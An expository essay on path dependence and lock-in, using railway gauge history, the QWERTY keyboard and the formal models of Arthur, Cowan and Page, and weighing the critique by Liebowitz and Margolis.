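# Path dependence and lock-in: how history fixes the form a technology takes, and whether that form can be steered

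## What it means for history to fix the form of a technology

Path dependence is the idea, from economics and economic history, that the outcome of a process can depend on the order of earlier events and not only on present conditions such as costs, tastes and engineering knowledge. It is one explanation for why a keyboard layout or a type of nuclear reactor can stay in general use long after the reasons for choosing it no longer apply. Paul David and W. Brian Arthur developed the idea in the 1980s, and economists have disagreed ever since about how common such cases are and how much harm they do.

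Whether people build a technology is a separate question from which variant they build, a variant being one of several technical forms that could serve the same purpose. In the 1820s two teams of engineers competed to build a railway between Liverpool and Manchester. George Stephenson's team wanted to set the rails 4 feet 8.5 inches (1,435 mm) apart, and its rivals wanted 5 feet 6 inches (1,676 mm). Whichever team won, there would have been a railway. Someone who dislikes where a technology is heading can therefore forgo it, which means deliberately not building it in any variant, or steer it, which means deliberately influencing which variant people build.

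The two questions are sometimes connected, because the choice of variant can decide whether a place gets a railway at all. A narrow track can take sharper curves, so a mountain line needs fewer tunnels and bridges. In the 1870s the American railway executive Edward Hulbert promoted narrow branch lines for districts where a line of ordinary width would not pay.

### From a mining tramway to most of the world's track

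Track gauge is the distance between the two rails. The coal tramways of late eighteenth-century Britain had many gauges, and a small group of them near Newcastle happened to use 4 feet 8 inches. Stephenson ran his early experiments with steam locomotives there in the 1810s. When he built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and was the first line meant only for steam, he kept that gauge and added half an inch to give the wheels more play. In *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert (2001) cites Robert Stephenson's testimony to a parliamentary commission that his father did not "propose" the gauge but "adopted" the one already in use in his home region. The rival team, by contrast, had treated the steam railway as a new engineering problem.

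Other builders took the Liverpool and Manchester as their model. Stephenson and his pupils used its gauge elsewhere in Britain and in Belgium, American engineers who came to see the line took the gauge home, and some engineers on the Continent laid track to fit British locomotives. Later lines nearly always matched the gauge of the lines they would connect with. By 2000, 58.2 percent of the world's railways used Stephenson's gauge, while 12.8 percent used the next most common, the 5-foot gauge of the former Soviet Union, Finland and Mongolia. In a 2008 encyclopedia article, Puffert argues that if the rival team had won the contract, or if Stephenson had gained his experience on almost any other tramway, the later history of gauge would have been different, "perhaps far different".

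That makes the choice of gauge path-dependent, meaning that its outcome depended on the order of earlier events. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, adds that these events can be remote in time and can include chance. None of the track or rolling stock of the early nineteenth century is still in use, so the durability of old equipment alone cannot explain why the gauge is. The gauge has lasted because wheels must fit rails, and a railway almost never replaces all of both at once.

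Stephenson's gauge spread because of increasing returns to adoption, which means that a variant becomes more attractive the more people have already adopted it. With railways, most of these returns came from a network effect, in which users gain from using the same thing as others. The size of this effect became clear in Britain in the 1840s, when lines of Stephenson's gauge met the 7-foot gauge that Isambard Kingdom Brunel had chosen for the Great Western Railway. At Gloucester, one such meeting point, passengers had to change carriages and porters had to move goods between waggons. In a report that appeared in The Spectator's *Uniformity of Gauge* in May 1846, royal commissioners listed the consequences, which included broken coal, pilfered merchandise, cattle that refused to enter a second waggon, and machinery too delicate to make the journey. They considered sliding axles, waggons carried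 on other waggons and removable boxes as remedies, and rejected them all.

The commissioners also noticed that differences in gauge had not mattered at first, because the early trunk lines served separate districts. Network effects made a common gauge valuable only after engineers had already chosen different ones. The same thing happened on a larger scale in North America. Puffert (2000), in *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890*, calculates that from 1855 to 1865 a train from the average starting point could reach only 17 or 18 percent of the continent's network before it met a different gauge.

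Learning by doing is another source of increasing returns, because building and using a variant makes it cheaper or better. The effect can be far stronger for reactors or cars than it was for railway gauge. Engineers did tend to stay with the gauge on which they had trained, and practice improved the machines. Sir George Clerk, speaking for the government in June 1846, told the House of Commons that trains on Stephenson's gauge now nearly equalled those on Brunel's, though Brunel's wider track still had room for more powerful engines (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*). But manufacturers built locomotives for all the usual gauges, and Puffert's evidence suggests they could do so cheaply without large volumes of any one gauge.

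### Switching costs and lock-in

A switching cost is the equipment, retraining and coordination needed to move to another variant. Clerk reported that altering the gauge of the existing British lines would cost at least £1 million. The commissioners thought it unjust to make the companies pay and would not make the public pay, so the government proposed to leave the broad lines alone and require Stephenson's gauge, with some exceptions, for new ones. The Great Western kept some of its broad track until a weekend in May 1892, when, according to Network Rail's *Why the end of the gauge war didn't standardise Britain's railway* (2021), workers ripped up the last of it.

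When switching costs are high enough, they produce lock-in, a state in which leaving the established variant costs each user, or all of them together, more than they expect to gain. A switch can be worthwhile for all users together but not for one acting alone. In the early 1880s most track in the American South had a 5-foot gauge, while nearly all the rest of the country used Stephenson's. A Southern company that converted alone would gain connections to the North but lose those to its neighbours. A few companies on the edge of the region converted anyway. The others waited, then converted together on 31 May and 1 June 1886, when work gangs narrowed 13,000 miles of track in 36 hours. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, points out that these railways were running a price-fixing cartel, and argues that it may have made the conversion possible by giving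 them a place to agree and a way to earn back the expense. The expense was modest, as Puffert gives an estimate of $150 a mile for track and equipment, so most of these companies had kept the old gauge largely because they had not made a joint decision to change it.

Today's standard-gauge railways are in a different position. Puffert reports that many of their engineers would choose a broader gauge if they could start afresh, but do not think the gain would repay the cost of conversion. A joint decision to convert would therefore not help them much.

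Lock-in can also loosen when the gain from leaving rises, even if the cost stays the same. Finland's gauge is 90 mm wider than the one in most of Europe. Trackopedia's *Change of gauge judged not cost effective* reports that a government study in April 2023 found that introducing the European gauge would not be cost-effective on transport grounds, but left room for considerations of security of supply. Those considerations have since become more prominent. Kuukasjärvi (2026), in *The European track gauge in Finland*, lists Russia's war against Ukraine, the closed eastern border, Finnish and Swedish membership of NATO and the need to move troops. *Spending limits session makes historic decision to launch Rail Nordica planning project*, from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, gives a preliminary estimate of more than €1.5 billion for a European-gauge line from the north of the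 country to Oulu. Saarela (2026), in *Rail Nordican edistäminen pääsee hyvin alkuun*, reported in September that the government has nonetheless authorised €46 million for planning track towards Oulu and Rovaniemi. That money is only for planning, and the line could open in the 2030s at the earliest.

### Three questions to ask of any case

The word "lock-in" often carries a complaint that history has saddled people with a bad technology and that somebody ought to have prevented it. That complaint bundles together three claims, which need separate evidence:

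1. Was the outcome open? It was if things could realistically have gone otherwise had small or unrelated events differed. Historians call such an outcome contingent.
2. Was it worse than a rival variant?
3. Could anyone have changed it with what people knew at the time?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. An outcome can be open, for example, without being inferior, and accident can even pick the better variant by luck. The promoters of Ohio's Mad River and Lake Erie Railroad reportedly bought a locomotive from another customer's cancelled order because they liked its novel whistle. They laid their track to fit it, at 4 feet 10 inches, and most of Ohio's railways then adopted this accidental gauge. Yet nothing in Puffert's account suggests that the extra inch and a half over standard gauge made trains run worse. Problems arose only when Ohio's network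 connected with neighbouring networks of a different gauge.

We can be more confident that Stephenson's gauge arose by accident than that it was worse than a broader one. The American engineers whom Puffert interviewed favoured a broader gauge, and the president of the Burlington Northern Railroad wrote in 1978 that a fresh start would probably put the rails at least 6 feet apart. Another authority of the same period thought the existing gauge was close to the best for general service. Gross notes that the best gauge depends on the purpose and operating conditions, although experts tend to prefer a wider one for speed, stability and capacity.

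Opinion was similarly divided in 1846. Clerk thought it highly probable that a country building all its railways for the first time would go "somewhat wider". The Spectator reported that February that the commissioners did not prefer the broad gauge even when they ignored the cost of conversion. According to Hansard, a peer complained in the House of Lords the same month that their report seemed to favour the broad gauge for everything except merchandise and then recommended the narrow. But the commissioners were considering Brunel's 7-foot broad gauge, so their verdict is weak evidence about the 5 feet 6 inches that Stephenson's rivals had proposed, and nobody ran the comparison that would settle the matter. The world's standard gauge is probably somewhat narrower than the ideal, and the loss is probably small.

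Even if that reading is right, it does not follow that anyone could have done better at the time. Locomotive builders did not begin to feel cramped by the gauge until the mid-1830s, several years after the Liverpool and Manchester had opened. The rival team's view in the 1820s that a wider gauge would be better was a guess, and changes in locomotive design soon removed much of the advantage that broad gauges briefly had. Puffert does not call the early choices wrong for their time or fault later railways for keeping to them.

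The answer is different for another fault of the same railways, their mixture of gauges, which Puffert considers the far greater source of waste. In January 1832 an unsigned writer in the *American Rail-road Journal* warned that the lines then under construction would soon intersect and that their differing widths would cause endless transfers and delays. The writer proposed that two or three of the principal states fix a width by law, or that a few large companies agree on one, but neither the states nor the companies did so. It is debatable whether this warning counts as "what people knew at the time", because it came from a single journalist and most builders still thought of railways as local substitutes for canals.

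Australia comes closer to a yes on all three questions. In the early 1850s New South Wales chose a gauge of 5 feet 3 inches and persuaded Victoria and South Australia to adopt it too. New South Wales then appointed a new chief engineer, who preferred Stephenson's gauge, and switched to that instead. Victoria had already ordered equipment and appealed to the British colonial administration, which declined to interfere. Fixing the mismatch would have cost an estimated £15,000 to £20,000 in 1853. The estimate had risen to £2.4 million by 1897 and £12.1 million by 1913. The governments knew of the problem when it was cheap to fix, although lines of different gauge were not expected to meet for a long time. The colonies later spent decades disputing how to divide the cost.

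### Who holds what

Few subjects have divided economic historians as sharply as path dependence. Puffert counted more than 250 messages about it on one of their email lists over five years, about three times as many as on the next most common topic. David and Arthur hold that early events, some accidental, can decide which variant of a technology wins, and that increasing returns can then keep an inferior one in place. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis hold that people who can foresee a better outcome have good reason to bring it about, so costly mistakes that somebody could profitably correct seldom last. For technologies that do not yet have a settled form, the philosopher Nick Bostrom is the best-known advocate of steering what people build instead of leaving it to chance or giving it up. In 2002 he gave the name "differential technological development" to hastening beneficial technologies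 relative to dangerous ones.

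## The case that early accidents decide which variant wins

David based his case on the history of the typewriter keyboard. He drew from it three conditions that together let early events have lasting effects. Arthur and a third economist, Robin Cowan, worked mainly with mathematical models. The models leave out most of what happens in a real market, but economists can use them to calculate how often an accident decides the result.

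### David's three conditions

In the 1890s American typewriter makers converged on the QWERTY layout, which David considers the wrong one. By then typewriters, typists, employers and typing schools formed a system that nobody had designed as a whole.

David calls the first condition technical interrelatedness, meaning the parts of a system have to fit together. A typist who has memorised one layout types badly on another, so firms had to consider which layout typists knew, and typists had to consider which machines firms owned.

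The second condition is economies of scale, which here amount to increasing returns to adoption. Each firm that bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY training a little more valuable to typists, and each newly trained typist made QWERTY machines more useful to other firms. Neither firms nor typists considered these benefits to others when deciding.

The third is quasi-irreversible investment, which is spending that people cannot easily recover if they change course. A typist's training is an example. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because the typist could take the new skill to another firm. But manufacturers could by then rearrange the keys cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

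Puffert explains that the first two conditions make gradual change impractical and rapid change expensive, because many people would have to switch at once, and that irreversibility adds the switching costs. David suspected that the past held many more such cases. But he said that how much of the world works this way was an "open empirical issue" that one story could not settle.

### Two kinds of adopter, arriving at random

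The theoretical problem was older than the keyboard debate. Alfred Marshall saw in 1890 that if several firms compete and each firm's costs fall as it grows, the market will go to whichever "first gets a good start", but he could not say which firm that would be. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, proposed modelling the chance events and following their effects step by step. His example is an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they drive on both. Once enough more drivers use one side than the other, everyone else joins them, and a dog running into the road on the first morning may have decided which side that was.

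According to *W. Brian Arthur*, a profile on a Santa Fe Institute website, four leading journals turned the paper down over six years. The published version is Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Its basic model has two variants, A and B, and two kinds of adopter. R-types have a natural preference for A and S-types for B. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each must choose on arrival, because the old machine has worn out. Each looks up what A and B currently offer and takes the better one for good. The payoffs, which Puffert sets out in numbers, rise by 1 for every ten earlier adoptions of the same variant:

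| Earlier adoptions of that variant | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-type choosing A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| R-type choosing B | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| S-type choosing A | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| S-type choosing B | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |

Suppose 50 people have chosen A and 40 have chosen B. The next S-type would get 13 from A and 14 from B, and so would choose B. If 70 had chosen A and 40 B, the same person would get 15 from A and 14 from B, and would choose A despite preferring B by nature. Once A's lead exceeds 20, every newcomer chooses A, and each choice makes the lead larger. B wins in the same way if it gets more than 20 ahead.

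Until then, A's lead goes up by one when an R-type arrives and down by one when an S-type does. This is a random walk, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. The walk ends when either variant leads by 21, if an adopter who is exactly indifferent at 20 follows natural taste. With equal numbers of both types, each variant wins half the time, and lock-in takes 21 × 21 = 441 adoptions on average. The order of arrival decides which one wins. If the first 21 adopters are all R-types, for example, everyone after them chooses A, and a run of 21 S-types at the start would lock in B in the same way.

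By the same arithmetic, A's probability of winning is its lead in adoptions plus 21, divided by 42. Each adoption before lock-in therefore shifts that probability by about 2.4 percentage points, and a chance order for ten machines at the start would raise it from 50 to 74 percent. Arthur defines a "small event" as one that lies outside the knowledge of an observer who knows everyone's tastes and costs. Such events can have causes, but because this observer doesn't know of them, he can predict that one variant will take the market but not which.

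Without increasing returns, early accidents don't affect the long-run outcome. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because engineers use the good dam sites first. If the payoffs in the table fell with adoption in the same way, a variant that got too far ahead would lose even the adopters who naturally prefer it. With equal numbers of each type of adopter, the market would always settle near an even split. Arthur and David call such a process ergodic, meaning that different early histories lead to the same long-run result.

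### How close the rivals have to be

An even split of tastes is a special case, and the result is sensitive to it. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical appendix on the model, sets out the standard gambler's-ruin formula for uneven splits. For Arthur's payoffs it gives these chances that the variant with fewer natural supporters wins:

| Split of natural supporters | Chance that the less popular variant wins |
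|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% |
| 51/49 | 30% |
| 52/48 | 16% |
| 55/45 | 1.5% |
| 60/40 | 0.02% |

With these payoffs, accidents decide the winner only when the variants start out nearly equal. A variant that 55 percent of adopters prefer is almost certain to win, even though the returns to adoption are just as strong as before. This limits how much the model can explain, and supporters of path dependence do not always point it out. Applying the model to a real case requires some reason to think that the rivals started out nearly level.

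How evenly split adopters must be for early accidents to decide the winner depends on how strongly payoffs rise with adoption. If payoffs rose by 5 for every ten adoptions instead of by 1, a lead of five would be enough for lock-in, and the less popular variant would win 27 percent of the time even at a 55/45 split, because fewer people would choose before lock-in and the majority would have less chance to pull ahead. The strength of adopters' preferences also matters. If payoffs rose at the original rate but S-types preferred B by four units instead of two, they would keep choosing B until A led by more than 40, and A would win only 34 percent of the time with equal numbers on both sides.

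Arthur notes that even with increasing returns, two variants can share a market if their improvements level off or if users' circumstances differ enough. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, coexisted into the 1920s because the mule could handle a wider range of cotton and manufacturers had access to different grades. In his purest example of one variant driving out another, the rivals had no obvious difference in merit. Some early clocks, including one of 1433 in Florence cathedral, had hands that turned anticlockwise, but that convention disappeared after about 1550.

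### A worse variant that everyone chooses

The model with two tastes shows how an outcome can be open, but it does not show that the outcome is bad. Some people prefer A and some prefer B, so neither is better for everybody. For the claim that a market can choose the worse variant, Arthur used a different set of payoffs, which are the same for all adopters:

| Earlier adoptions of that variant | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
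|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Choosing B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

B's payoff starts at 4 and A's at 10, but B's rises by 3 for every ten adoptions while A's rises by only 1. The first adopter therefore takes A. The second does too, because A's payoff has risen slightly and B's is still 4. Everyone after them also makes the best choice for themselves at the time by taking A, so B never gets the experience that would have made it better. If the first hundred people all choose A, their payoffs add up to 1,495. Had they all chosen B, the total would have been 1,885, about a quarter more.

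These payoffs also illustrate Arthur's claim that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo lock-in. A subsidy of 1 unit for each adopter of B would change nobody's mind. Before anyone has chosen, it would take a total of 63 units, spread over the first 20 adopters, to bring B level with A. After 50 people have chosen A, it would take about 207 units, and after 100, about 435. Arthur also warns that a government trying to keep two such technologies in balance, such as road and rail freight, may find that small subsidies do nothing for the one that has fallen behind, while large ones drive out the other.

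Chance plays no part in this second case, however, because all adopters are alike. The order in which they arrive makes no difference, and A would win every time. Arthur's first table therefore supports the claim that accidents can decide which variant wins, and his second supports the claim that a market can settle on an inferior one. In a later paper, *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David drew the same distinction in general terms, arguing that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure.

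### When nobody knows which variant is better

Cowan's 1987 thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, shows how an outcome can be both accidental and bad. Arthur's adopters know what each variant offers when they choose. Cowan instead assumes that adopters are unsure of each variant's merit and learn about a technology only by using it, and that use also improves it. Economists call repeated choice between options of unknown merit a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines can keep playing the one that has paid best so far or spend money trying the others.

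Chance can affect which option is chosen even without increasing returns, as a simple example shows. Suppose an established option is known to succeed half the time. A new one succeeds 60 percent of the time, but the chooser does not know this and begins by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The chooser is short-sighted and always uses whichever option currently looks better, trying the new one in a tie. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the estimated success rate of the new option is (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2). This falls below one half as soon as failures outnumber successes, and the chooser then goes back to the established option.

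Let *x* be the probability that the chooser abandons the better option. The first trial fails 40 percent of the time, and the chooser then abandons the option immediately. The other 60 percent of the time it succeeds, and the option's record must then fall two steps instead of one, each with probability *x*. So *x* = 0.4 + 0.6*x*², and the solution that applies is *x* = 2/3. Two times out of three, the chooser abandons the better option and never returns to it, because an unused option produces no new evidence.

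This chooser never stays with a worse newcomer permanently, but it usually rejects a better one. A new option that succeeds only 40 percent of the time is certain to lose its place eventually. The size of the difference matters, as it did in Arthur's model, and a newcomer that succeeded 90 percent of the time would be rejected only one time in nine. But an advantage of 60 percent to 50 is not enough to protect the better option, even though it is not trivial.

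Longer testing reduces the risk of rejecting a better option. Someone who kept testing until failures led successes by five would wrongly reject the new option only 13 percent of the time, and waiting for a lead of ten would bring the figure below 2 percent. But if the new option really is worse, a longer test means using it more, and a planner who cares more about the near future than the distant future will eventually stop testing. So in Cowan's model, even an authority that decides every adoption cannot rule out the inferior technology taking over. Such an authority still does better on average than a free market, which fits the intuition that individual users have little reason to experiment for the benefit of others.

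Increasing returns make the decision harder to reverse. If several technologies are uncertain and none improves with use, the authority can always return to one it had put aside when another has a disappointing run. With learning by using, it eventually settles on one technology for good. Cowan's simulations suggest that stronger learning effects make this happen sooner and make the worse technology more likely to win. He did not prove either conjecture, but both agree with the effect of raising the returns in Arthur's model. Cowan applied the argument to nuclear power, where he thought the dominant type of reactor was probably inferior.

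An error of this kind need not be anyone's fault. A better outcome was possible, but the authority made the best use of what it knew.

### Increasing returns are not proof of an accident

*An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (Page, 2005) shows that even if a technology got better or cheaper as it spread, its victory need not have depended on an early accident. Scott Page, who studies complex systems and politics, illustrates this with balls in an urn, as David had done. The standard version, the Polya urn, starts with two balls of different colours. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely on the next draw. The urn can settle at any mixture, say 80/20 or 63/37, depending on the early draws.

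Page then changes the rules in favour of brown. Drawing a maroon ball adds one ball of each colour, while drawing a brown one adds a batch of brown balls that gets larger in each round. Both colours still have increasing returns, because brown starts in the majority, so adding one of each raises maroon's share. Yet brown always ends up with nearly all the balls. Page thinks that the petrol car was like this, and would have beaten steam and electricity however many times history was rerun. Arthur had suggested that petrol won through a small temporary lead in the 1890s. Both accept that all the rivals improved as they spread, so settling their disagreement requires knowing how good each kind of car was and could have become.

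Path dependence also doesn't require any option to reinforce itself. Page describes an urn with four colours in which drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, while green and brown are paired in the same way. No colour makes itself more likely on the next draw, but the long-run balance between the two pairs still depends on the early draws. Complementary technologies can behave the same way. A new typing school makes typewriters with the layout it teaches more attractive without making a second school more attractive, but the schools and typewriters together can still shut out a rival layout.

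Page also distinguishes a process in which each step depends on the past from one in which the long-run result depends on it. In early Stuart England, Page notes, men took turns in elected office, so who held a seat at any time depended on who had held it before, but over the long run each eligible man held it about equally often. A historian can therefore show that every step in a technology's development followed from the one before without showing that the technology could have ended up in a different form.

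The other concerns order. Three maroon draws and one brown leave a Polya urn in the same state in any order, and Page reserves the term "path dependence" for processes in which the order of past outcomes matters as well as the totals. Arthur's model with two tastes does not meet that strict standard, because adopters look only at how many people have chosen each variant. It is still path dependent in the broader sense that David and Arthur use, since the order in which R-types and S-types arrive determines those totals.

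### What the models assume

Arthur acknowledged his model's simplifications. Adopters cannot wait for a variant to improve, and their payoffs depend on how many people have already chosen it but not on how many will choose it later. Nobody owns either variant, so nobody gains by promoting it or selling it cheaply at first. Adopters also cannot agree to start with the variant that will be better later. The lack of an owner matters a good deal in the slow-starter case, because an owner of B who expected to profit from later users would have good reason to cover the 63 units it takes to get B started.

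The assumption of limited foresight is easier to defend for some technologies than others. Puffert cites the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote that Arthur's approach applies where "expectations are based on limited information", and points out that this is usual for new products in untested markets. David had argued that lock-in may happen before anyone knows what the alternatives would have been worth. If the people choosing in Arthur's second table could see only the first column, neither they nor an owner of B would know that a better outcome was possible.

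Foresight about other people's choices can even make lock-in more likely. When a variant's value depends on how many others will use it, as with a keyboard or a railway gauge, buyers try to guess which one will win. David suggests that a system can win merely because enough people expect it to, and Arthur notes in the abstract of his 1989 paper that rational expectations about later adopters can strengthen the tendency to lock in. An S-type who expects A to win has a reason to adopt it before its lead reaches 21, which leaves less time for an early accident to average out.

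## The case that markets correct costly mistakes

In Arthur's model, adopters cannot see ahead and nobody owns the variants they choose between. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argue that the more pessimistic results depend on these assumptions. They reason that in a real market, anyone who finds a way to avoid a large loss can profit from it. People who know of a better path and would benefit from it will pay to get onto it. If ordinary buying and selling cannot achieve this, somebody has a reason to invent a contract or a sales strategy that can. They accept that correctable mistakes can last but expect this to be rare, and wrote in 1995 that nobody had convincingly documented a case in a market.

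### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis think the idea of path dependence owes much of its appeal to a confusion. Readers accept the obvious claim that the past affects the present, and then accept too easily that it has trapped people in bad technologies. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence to separate these claims.

Suppose that at time *t*₀ someone takes an action *a*₀ from a set of possible actions *A*₀, and that this affects which options are open later. The value of an action is the present value of its net benefits to everyone, with later benefits and costs counting for less than earlier ones.

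- **First-degree:** the early action affects later options. This carries no implication that any other action in *A*₀ would have had a higher value.
- **Second-degree:** at *t*₀ no known alternative had a higher value than *a*₀, but later events reveal that one did.
- **Third-degree:** at *t*₀ people knew of an alternative with a higher value, and *a*₀ was the choice all the same.

A country's choice of which side of the road to drive on is first-degree if both sides are equally good. Stephenson's gauge is probably second-degree, because its drawbacks emerged only after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened. A third-degree case could arise if most buyers preferred one variant but bought another, not knowing that the others shared their preference. Liebowitz and Margolis also count a case as third-degree if everyone understands that switching today would be worth the cost but nobody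 switches.

They hold that only the third degree shows a market failure. Standard economics already allows for equipment that lasts and for decisions that turn out badly. A firm will sensibly keep an old machine as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one. People may regret a second-degree outcome, but they could not have done better with what they knew.

Liebowitz and Margolis judge outcomes by a remediability test taken from the economist Oliver Williamson. An outcome counts as inefficient only if a feasible alternative is or was better after counting all costs, including those of finding out what people want, negotiating with them and administering any policy. A critic therefore has to name a specific alternative, because almost any real outcome looks poor beside an ideal one. Today's standard railway gauge does not count as inefficient if engineers are right that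 converting to a broader one would cost more than it gained.

### How the slow starter could win

In Arthur's second table, variant A gives the first adopter a payoff of 10 and B only 4, so everyone takes A, although B would be better for a large market. Whether this is a third-degree failure, as it seems to be, depends on who knows what the table contains. If nobody knows the later columns, choosing A is at most a second-degree error. It is a third-degree error only if somebody knows that B is better and fails to profit from the knowledge, while adopters see nothing beyond their own immediate payoff. Liebowitz and Margolis consider this combination unlikely.

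Adopters with foresight might choose B without any help. In *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) suppose that each adopter's payoff depends on how many people eventually choose the same variant, as in a network. With 100 adopters, each would get 20 from A or 34 from B, so people who expected that many would choose B. Liebowitz and Margolis consider such foresight ordinary, like that of newlyweds who buy a dinner service for eight before they know three other couples in town.

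But adopters must expect one another to choose B, as well as foresee the size of the market. Someone who expected the other 99 to choose A would get only 4 by choosing B, so everyone choosing A is also stable. This is why Arthur could argue that rational expectations sometimes make lock-in worse.

An owner can solve this problem by paying people to go first. Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate this with two sites where firms benefit from having other firms nearby. The owner of the better site can offer the first arrivals cheap leases and recover the money from the higher rents that later arrivals will pay. The owner of a patented technology can likewise charge early adopters less and later ones more.

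Arthur's figures show how this could work. Here payoffs depend only on earlier adoptions, as Arthur intended, and rise in steps after every ten adopters. Suppose that B has an owner and that A is free to everyone. To match what A offers, the owner must pay the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each, for a total of 90. (The figure of 63 in the previous section assumed that payoffs rise a little with every adopter.) The owner can charge 3 from the 31st adopter and 6 from the 41st, and so recovers the subsidy by the 50th, ignoring interest. After 100 adopters the owner has a net gain of 750.

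If A also has an owner, the two owners can compete for early adopters, and neither can profitably spend more than the total payoff its variant will create. Liebowitz and Margolis count in steps of ten adopters, according to a note in their paper, and on that basis the limits for 100 adopters are 1,450 for A and 1,750 for B. They give the same figure for A but 2,090 for B. Their 1998 article prints the table with an eleventh column, and including it for B gives exactly 2,090, so they seem to have compared 110 adopters of B with 100 of A. They also say that B becomes the better choice after 50 adoptions, but the two totals are not equal until 70.

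The correction leaves B ahead but narrows its advantage. An owner of B who could not capture all of B's value might still outbid an owner of A who captured all of A's. The share of B's value that its owner could fail to capture and still match that bid falls from 31 percent with the printed figure to 17 percent with the correct one.

Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that this trap requires an unusual pair of technologies, in which the one that starts out worse gains more from each adoption. Network effects would probably help two rival standards about equally, in which case the standard that is better for the first adopter is also better for the hundredth. The trap is more plausible where one technology has much more room to improve through learning than the other.

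It is less clear how much of this counts against Arthur, because his 1983 paper explicitly excluded patentable techniques, proprietary methods and trade secrets. The argument about ownership shows where his model does not apply, but it does not cover cases such as track gauge. Nobody owned a gauge, so nobody could subsidise a better one and charge later railways for it. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that users of an unowned technology can agree to switch together, as the Southern railways did in 1886, or that one very large user may find it worthwhile to switch alone.

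### What David and Puffert reply

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, objects to the classification. He defines path dependence as a property of a process whose long-run result depends on its own history, whereas the three degrees grade results by how good they are. An honest mistake could therefore count as second-degree even if the process would have ended in the same place whatever anyone did.

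David also says that market failure was never his main point and that he aimed to bring history into economics. This is hard to reconcile with the end of his 1985 article, where he wrote that the typewriter industry had standardised too early on the "wrong system" and that decentralised decisions had kept it there. Liebowitz and Margolis read that as a third-degree claim. Puffert considers it a minor remark and thinks David may have meant only that a joint move to another keyboard would be expensive to organise.

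The two sides define "lock-in" differently. David and Arthur use it for any state, good or bad, that people will not leave without some outside shock. In their 1998 article, Liebowitz and Margolis use it for an inferior outcome when people know of something better and could switch without great expense. David finds the second definition close to incoherent, because if everyone would gain from a move even after paying all the costs of arranging it, nothing should be keeping them where they are. On this view, these third-degree cases are rare because of how Liebowitz and Margolis define them, so their rarity is little evidence about how markets perform.

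David's more damaging point is that a mistake that would have been cheap to avoid at the start can be very expensive to undo. Asking only whether undoing it now is worth the cost ignores the loss that made the cost so high. The remediability test partly allows for this, since it counts past remedies, but only if somebody could have known of them. David argues that pioneers rarely think about the larger system that will grow around their work.

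People spend heavily on patching mistakes, which keeps most of them from becoming spectacular. One example is the repair of computer programs that could not handle the year 2000. *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999) cites an expected bill of $300 billion. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey thought this small on a world scale, and David replied that it roughly equaled a decade of foreign direct investment in emerging markets. Such repairs count as productive investment, although some of the money is a delayed cost of earlier decisions.

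David concludes that governments should seldom try to pick a winner, but might delay an irreversible commitment until people know more. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, objects that officials would need to know what information was still to come and when they had enough.

Puffert accepts more of the critics' argument. He agrees that people try to profit from what they foresee, and that remediability is a useful test for government policy. But the cases that interest supporters of path dependence usually involve new technologies, where foresight is poor. Such cases are second-degree, but their effects can still be large. In Arthur's example, the adopters of A lose just as much whether or not anyone could have known that B would turn out better. Puffert adds that accidents can also determine which firm makes the profits, which the three degrees don't cover.

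Liebowitz and Margolis themselves say that second-degree path dependence is common. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a loss that nobody could have foreseen deserves economists' attention.

### Whether a planner would have avoided the error

Cowan's model, in which people learn about a technology only by using it, falls on the border between second- and third-degree path dependence, and Liebowitz and Margolis class it as third-degree. A central planner would take into account what each trial teaches later users, so it might avoid locking in the worse technology. But Cowan found that the planner can also settle on the worse technology permanently.

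These positions are compatible, because a planner can do better on average and still make mistakes. In the earlier example of a short-sighted chooser, longer testing cut the chance of wrongly rejecting the better option from two in three to 13 percent. If the extra testing is worth its cost, the errors it prevents are third-degree and those that remain are second-degree. A historian looking at a single rejected technology might be unable to tell which kind of error the rejection was.

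Liebowitz and Margolis call the market's failing remediable "in principle", but they leave out the cost of setting up this planner and giving it the right incentives, a cost their own test would count. They also note a problem with calling either technology superior, because how good a technology is depends on what people have learned about it, which depends on the path they took.

### Britain's small coal wagons

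Until the mid-twentieth century, Britain's railways carried coal in small wagons, many of which belonged to the collieries. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen called them "silly little bobtailed carriages" and blamed their survival on the tracks, terminals and shunting yards built around them. Van Vleck (1997) defended the small wagons, arguing that they could bring coal close to local customers in modest amounts, which saved on expensive delivery by road. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) found this defence convincing.

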